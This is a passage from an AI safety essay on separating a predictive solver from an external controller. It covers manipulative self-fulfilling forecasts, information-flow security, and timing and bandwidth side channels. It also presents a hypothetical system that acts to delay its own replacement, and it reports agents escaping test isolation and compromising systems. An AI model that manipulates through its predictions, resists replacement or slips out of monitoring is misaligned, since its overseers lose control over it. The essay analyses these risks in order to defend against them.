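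### Predictions that change what they predict

Manipulation through predictions needs more explanation because an honest forecast can also change the world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it forecasts a rise and sell when it forecasts a fall, so the price moves as forecast. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle makes.

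Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-aware* if it considers the effects of its forecast when choosing one, and *consequence-blind* if it doesn't. A consequence-aware oracle might choose whichever forecast makes the world easiest to predict, and they warn that a world in which everyone is dead could be very predictable. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one best forecast and no reason to influence anything.

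Training on past data cannot make an oracle consequence-blind, because the data contain no cases where its own forecast affected the outcome. Consequence-aware and consequence-blind oracles would do equally well on that data and differ only once people began to use them. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle blind to every influence of its forecasts is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

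Stuart Armstrong's partial solution is to hide a small share of forecasts until the events have happened and train the oracle only on those. The oracle learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, though it may still know that people usually do read it. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone being asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may choose an answer that impresses friends.

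Self-fulfilling forecasts can return even if each oracle ignores its own influence. Suppose two companies each use such an oracle to forecast the price of computer chips. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's. Each therefore adjusts to the forecast it predicts the other will make, and the pair may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast even if neither has any knowledge of itself.

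Withholding situational knowledge can even cause this kind of problem. In another of Byrnes's examples, people secretly watch a system's expectations about share prices. They buy when it expects a rise and do nothing when it expects a fall. The rises it expects then come true more often than the falls, so training gradually teaches it never to expect a fall. One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the system that people read its expectations and act on them. It could then learn why the prices rose, but it would also have both pieces of knowledge his original proposal was meant to keep apart.

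### Where ignorance does harm

Bengio has more recently proposed a safe predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Wiblin describes the central idea as no longer training AI to predict what a person would say or to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio believes this change could make AI honest and has been developing mathematical proofs to support the claim.

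A predictor of this kind could also act as a guard for a more dangerous system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explores how to find a context-dependent upper limit on the probability of breaking a given safety rule. Suppose operators block any action for which this limit is above 1 percent. If an overconfident oracle calculates a limit of 0.5 percent for an action whose true risk is 5 percent, the action goes ahead. Any resulting harm is the same whether or not the oracle has goals or represents its role as a guard.

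Information about the oracle's reliability has to be held somewhere, but it could be held in a controller. If the controller's records show that the oracle underestimates the risks of chemical processes by a factor of ten, the controller can multiply those estimates by ten before comparing them with the threshold. Information about a solver's competence can keep most of its benefit when it is moved out of the solver, provided the solver's errors appear in a record of past results.

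Gaps in self-knowledge do more harm when the solver has to make decisions between the controller's checks. If the solver's self-model omits its weakness at long division, it won't use a calculator. If the controller checks only at the end of each paragraph, the solver may have based several steps on a wrong quotient by then.

A solver can make errors if it doesn't know where its beliefs came from. Byrnes doubted his own proposal partly because this knowledge is useful to a system. Suppose the oracle in Mexico starts with no opinion about a treatment, then analyses the data and estimates an 80 percent chance that it works. It then reads in newspapers that the oracle in Mexico recommends the treatment, and it has learned that this oracle is right four times in five. If it doesn't recognise itself and treats the report as an independent second opinion, it raises its estimate to 94 percent, although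 it has only read its own conclusion. A good enough third-person model might show that the recommendation came from the same data, but a system that recognised its own work would avoid the error easily.

### Whether the dangerous kind stays behind

Metareasoning mainly requires a system to know its own competence, while planned resistance, manipulation and test-dependent behaviour require it to know its situation. A critic can therefore object that an external controller removes the wrong kind of self-knowledge. *MetaCtrl*, for example, does not remove anything its solver already represents about what it is and who reads its answers.

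A defender could reply that competence knowledge helps a system acquire situational knowledge. Suppose a solver has a record of whether "process 7" does well or badly at each of ten kinds of task. Such a record could show 1,024 different patterns, enough in principle to pick out one system from a thousand. If the solver has also read published test results for many AI models, it could work out which model process 7 is. To identify itself, it would then need only some sign that process 7 produces its own outputs.

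A real record of right and wrong answers would identify a type of system better than a particular one, because very little of the variation in Blandfort and Pawar's ability test was specific to the individual model. But knowing the type may be enough to matter for safety, since a solver that infers it is a recent language model can use what its training data contained about how companies test, deploy and replace such models.

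It could reach the same conclusion without a performance record. Rubi and Johannes suggest that a system might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes considers how to stop a system from connecting its own processing with what it has read about how people use AI. He thought it was impossible to remove all knowledge of AI from the system's data. He still liked self-unawareness but had not found a precise definition of it. The remaining option was an overseer that watches the system learn and deletes the connection as soon as it forms, but he saw no way to build one.

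The strength of the defender's reply depends on what else the solver knows. If a solver was trained on most of the internet and receives its questions from users in a chat window, its performance record is only one of many clues about itself, and withholding it would change little. A solver trained only on formal proofs has almost nothing from which to infer that companies, users and off switches exist, even with the record. The record matters most for a solver that has broad knowledge of the world but very few clues about itself, which is the kind Byrnes wanted to build.

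## What separating solver and controller can and cannot secure

A solver with few clues about itself stays that way only if it receives no new ones, and a controller that holds a lot of information about the solver is an obvious source. Putting the two in separate modules isn't enough, because the controller has to send the solver some information to control it. Security researchers treat problems like this as questions of *information flow*, meaning which parts of a system can affect which others, and by what route.

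### Noninterference

The strictest common requirement is *noninterference*, which dates from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other later observes. In a military system, for example, a user without clearance should see the same outputs whether or not someone else is working on secret files.

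Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the requirement as an equation:

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

Here α is any sequence of actions, *a* is one further action, and dom(a) is the part of the system that performs *a*. The function *test* gives the output of *a* after α. The function *purge* deletes from α every action by a part that must not affect dom(a). The system is secure if these deletions never change the output of *a*.

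Suppose the controller logs an error, the solver reads a line of its problem, the controller lowers its estimate of the solver's accuracy, and the solver then writes its next line. Purging the controller's actions leaves only the solver's reading before that next line. If the solver writes the same line with or without those actions, and the same holds for every other possible sequence, the controller's records don't interfere with the solver.

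Nobody can try every sequence, so Rushby gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem*, which needs only conditions on single steps. Two states of the machine are equivalent if they look the same to the solver. The solver's actions must produce the same output in equivalent states, and any action must take equivalent states to equivalent states. The controller's actions must leave the machine in a state equivalent to the one before. A system that meets these conditions satisfies the equation for sequences of any length.

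A controller that can stop its solver fails this test by design, since deleting the stop order changes what the solver does. Rushby's *channel control* is a better fit. His example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header, which the network's switches have to read, goes through a bypass. The policy lets information reach the network only by those two routes. In the external-controller design, the only route from the controller's records to the solver would be a list of permitted instructions.

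Rushby adds that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Likewise, channel control could guarantee that the solver learns about the records only through the instructions, but the instructions might still reveal a lot about the records.

### Labels in written code and in trained networks

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes suggested labeling some variables as self-knowledge and others as part of the world-model, then checking that the two never mix. This puts the boundary inside the solver, between its record of its own operations, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and its description of the world. Full noninterference is a more reasonable aim there, because the description of the world doesn't have to depend on that record. Byrnes hoped the check would give a strong guarantee even if nobody understood the world-model in detail.

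Checks of this kind exist for ordinary programs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) surveys *security-type systems*, which label each variable and check the program before it runs. With Byrnes's labels, the checker would reject a line of code that copied the solver's error count into the world-model. It would also reject "if the error count is above ten, add 'long division is hard' to the world-model". That line copies nothing, but it creates an *implicit flow* because the count determines whether the entry is added.

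A check that monitors only the running program can miss an implicit flow. If the error count is below ten, the program adds no entry, so the check has nothing to examine, but the missing entry still shows that the count is low. A checker that analyzes the code in advance covers both cases, but it also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that makes an entry depend on the error count and then immediately overwrites the entry with a fixed value.

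A trained network has no such variables to label, because nothing marks which of its billions of weights belong to the world-model. Ordinary training also adjusts the weights according to the network's own prediction errors, so under the checker's rules every adjusted weight would count as dependent on information about the network's performance. The label would then no longer distinguish one adjusted weight from another, and it wouldn't show that the network had a concept of itself.

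Labelling a network's inputs leads to a similar difficulty. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. If one of 30 messages in a solver's context came from the controller's records, everything the solver wrote afterwards would carry the self-knowledge label, and the label would soon cover most of the system.

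Engineers can still prove properties of the code around the network. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for systems that call language models, in which every value has a label and each conversation with a model has a single label for the whole conversation. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, even if the program runs code that the model wrote.

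They also tested an agent written in the language on simulated banking tasks with malicious instructions in some of the data. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, a leading defence, did with its security checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate.

A language like this could ensure that the controller's records reach the solver's context only through approved instructions, but it could not remove anything the solver had learned in training. The guarantee also covers only what is tracked. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracking runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the security checks block a run can reveal one bit of a secret, so enough retries can reveal all of it.

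### What timing gives away

The timing of a message can also carry information. Suppose a controller takes 0.1 seconds to approve a routine step and one second when the solver seems to be in trouble. A solver that can read a clock could infer from the delay how the controller judged its last step, even if the instruction is "continue" both times. A language model, which has no clock of its own, could measure the delay from timestamps in its context.

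Reading the program's code may not reveal such a leak. Sabelfeld and Myers describe two branches that contain the same number of instructions, but one usually finishes sooner because the data it needs is already in fast memory. They conclude that a system protects information only relative to a model of what an observer can detect. The guarantees in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), for instance, don't cover timing.

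One remedy is to deliver every instruction on a fixed schedule. If 36 of 40 decisions take 0.1 seconds and the other four take one second, the solver waits 7.6 seconds in total without the schedule. If the schedule makes every decision take one second, it waits 40 seconds. Denying the solver access to a clock adds less delay, but a solver that runs equipment or works to a deadline may need one.

### How much a signal can carry

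Since some information has to reach the solver, a designer may try to limit the amount. A signal with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

| Signal | Direction | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of four interventions | To the solver | 2 bits |
| 40 such interventions | To the solver | 80 bits |
| One time budget, chosen from eight levels | To the solver | 3 bits |
| A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000 | To the controller | About 86,000 bits |

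The last figure is 5,000 × log₂ 150,000, or 5,000 × 17.2. The signal to the controller can therefore carry about a thousand times as much information as 40 interventions can carry back.

Real signals usually carry less than the maximum because some values are much more common than others. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, Wen and colleagues' trained controller chose "continue" in 77.2 percent of decisions, "think faster" in 7.6 percent and "stop" in 5.0 percent, which leaves 10.2 percent for "skip unnecessary steps". With these shares, a decision carries on average at most

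−Σ p log₂ p ≈ 1.1 bits

so 40 decisions carry about 45 bits. The solver learns even less if it could have predicted some of the decisions from its own reasoning.

Costa and colleagues build limits like these into FIDES, a system for protecting AI agents. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. If a separate model reads an untrusted email and can return only yes or no, a policy may allow the answer to affect an important action, because the email's influence is at most one bit. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, since a harmless value and a real leak can look identical.

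A bit count also leaves out what the bits are about. One bit can answer the question "is something steering me?", and 33 bits can pick out one person from eight billion. The solver can also use what it already knows to infer more. Choosing one of four sentences takes only two bits, but a solver trained on the internet can work out what kind of system would send such a sentence.

This is a particular problem when the instruction is text in the solver's own context, as with *MetaCtrl*. The instructions to think faster and to skip steps both begin with "Let's", so they read like something the solver might have written. The instruction to stop reasoning sounds more like an order. But wording an instruction in the solver's voice may not disguise it. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models usually disowned a word he had inserted into their earlier response.

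Even "continue", which adds no text, can give the solver information. A solver that knew about the other three instructions could infer from their absence that the controller's assessment did not call for intervention. This is the same kind of implicit flow as the missing entry in the world-model.

A signal reveals less to the solver if it stays out of the solver's context. A clock routine can halt a chess search without anything in the search registering it. The software around a language model can similarly cut off its reasoning at a limit without notifying it, but if the model then has to write an answer, it can detect that the reasoning breaks off. The answer may also be worse than if the model had been able to finish reasoning. *MetaCtrl* avoids the abrupt cutoff by prompting the solver to conclude, though the prompt itself gives the solver some information.

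### A readable table or a language model

How much information a controller contains depends heavily on how engineers build it. For example, a controller might use a table of performance profiles that gives the expected gain from another minute of work at five levels of difficulty and ten points in time. A person can read all 50 entries and confirm that none concerns the machine's owners, location or users.

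Wen and colleagues built *MetaCtrl*'s four-billion-weight controller from a general-purpose language model, so it probably already had a good deal of information about AI systems and the companies that make them. Training added information about how solvers respond to being hurried. The controller's standing instructions also begin with the statement that it controls a frozen mathematical reasoner. The same module thus has both competence knowledge about the solver and at least some situational knowledge about its own role, a combination that moving the self-model was supposed to prevent.

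This controller can give only four instructions, so it has few ways to use its general knowledge. But such knowledge isn't enough to make a good controller. When Wen and colleagues tried much larger language models without training them as controllers, the solver's average accuracy fell. Their results don't show whether a controller without a language model's general knowledge could learn the job as well.

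*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises a further objection to using a language model to enforce security rules. There is no precise specification of what the model should allow, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy. With explicit rules, a person can explain each decision, check the rules against a specification, and tighten them without permitting anything new. A performance table has similar advantages. For example, if an engineer lowers the maximum running time in the table, no run can exceed the old maximum.

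A table works only if there are numbers to look up. A route planner can report the length of its current route, but a page of reasoning has no obvious measure of quality. Some methods use the solver's confidence instead. Wen and colleagues compare *MetaCtrl* with two of these and with TALE, which gives the solver a length budget before it starts. The figures are averages over four tests.

| Method | Basis for control | Qwen3-8B: accuracy (%) | Reduction in length (%) | Qwen3-14B: accuracy (%) | Reduction in length (%) |
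|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | None | 67.0 | – | 71.0 | – |
| TALE | A budget set in advance | 65.0 | 26.0 | 70.2 | 17.5 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 68.0 | 32.4 | 72.7 | 25.2 |
| ASAG | Confidence and the solver's internal attention | 69.9 | 31.2 | 74.0 | 26.9 |
| *MetaCtrl* | The solver's written reasoning | 70.5 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 53.7 |

ASAG came within 0.6 points of *MetaCtrl*'s accuracy on the smaller solver and 0.1 points on the larger one. But it saved much less computation, shortening the larger solver's output by only about half as much as *MetaCtrl* did. ASAG could still be a good choice for someone who cares more about inspecting the controller than about reducing the solver's computation. Unlike *MetaCtrl*, it requires access to the solver's internal numbers.

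### One agent in two parts

Checking each module separately can miss what they do together. Suppose a theatre company wants to sell more tickets. The solver predicts how many tickets the company will sell if it takes a given action. The controller submits variations on the best plan so far to the solver, and stops when it estimates that further improvement would be too small to be worth the time. A third program carries out the best plan found.

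Although the solver only makes predictions and the controller only compares numbers, together they have everything an agent needs: a set of possible actions, a model of the world for testing them, and a criterion for choosing among the results.

Suppose the solver predicts sales of 10,000 if the system offers a discount and 10,400 if it persuades the managers to postpone replacing the ticketing software. The second prediction is higher because the solver has learned that such replacements tend to disrupt sales. The software due for replacement is this system, but neither the solver nor the controller represents that fact. The controller picks the plan with the higher prediction, so the system acts to delay its own replacement.

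Planned resistance of this kind normally requires situational knowledge. Here, the equivalent of that knowledge is split between the solver, which has a third-person description of the ticketing software, and the wiring, which connects the solver's predictions to what that software does. Keeping the word "I" out of both modules would therefore not prevent such resistance.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* similarly treats a language model's outputs, and whatever the surrounding software does with them, as actions that close a loop between the model's predictions and its environment. Whether a solver and controller form such a loop depends on what they are connected to. *MetaCtrl* and its solver produce answers to mathematics problems, and the controller never compares actions by their effects in the world. The same solver would be part of a different kind of system if it had access to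 email and a controller that ranked plans.

A separate boundary between the whole system and the world offers some protection against a combined agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and placing a *reference monitor* between it and everything it can affect. The monitor checks each requested action against an explicit policy, whether the request comes from an attack, a mistake or a misaligned goal. In the theatre example, it could allow price changes and block messages to managers without anyone having to find out what the solver knows about itself.

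The monitor has to cover every route to the outside, including indirect ones. The paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, in test runs meant to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared service for installing software. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A solver and controller that both write to the same log or memory could have a similar unplanned channel.

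### When separation brings a real gain

Separating the solver from the controller is most useful when the controller is small, because it then has little information to misuse and people can inspect what it has. The main drawback is lower efficiency, as the comparison between ASAG and *MetaCtrl* suggests.

Keeping the signals narrow in both directions also helps. A narrow signal to the solver gives it fewer clues about itself. A narrow signal to the controller stops it from learning about users and companies from the solver's text, and gives the solver fewer ways to influence it. But it also makes the controller's predictions worse. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Qwen predicted Llama's results less well when it couldn't see Llama's answers. And with only four fixed instructions, the controller can't point out a particular mistake, as it can with the advice used in *Meta-R1*.

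Costa and colleagues found that partial restrictions need not reduce performance much. With security checks off, the machinery that FIDES uses to hide information from its main model reduced performance by 6.3 percent compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent did under the same kind of enforcement, because selectively hiding sensitive data left it free to do more. They rejected full noninterference as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no action that outsiders might see.

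The solver must also stay frozen. If engineers train it together with the controller, it can learn to anticipate the controller's decisions, which moves control back into the solver. Wen and colleagues' results show no loss of accuracy from freezing. On their 7-billion-parameter solver, *MetaCtrl* averaged 59.0 percent with reasoning 47.3 percent shorter, while TH2T, a method that retrains the solver, averaged 54.5 percent with reasoning 32.6 percent shorter. Freezing becomes a disadvantage over time, because a frozen solver can't learn from its mistakes. It also preserves any self-knowledge the solver already has, so it keeps the solver ignorant of itself only if the solver was ignorant to begin with.

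Finally, the controller's reward should not depend on effects in the world. Wen and colleagues rewarded theirs for correct, short answers to problems with known solutions, so influencing people could not increase its reward. A controller rewarded for ticket sales would learn to favour whatever reasoning led to sales, including reasoning about how to manipulate customers. Avoiding this means engineers can train the controller only on tasks where someone can check the answer without waiting to see its effects, which rules out much of the business and policy advice for which people might want a powerful solver.

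Meeting some of these conditions does not make up for missing another. The theatre's controller only has to compare two numbers, so it could be tiny and fully readable, with narrow signals and a frozen solver, but it is still dangerous because those numbers are ticket sales.
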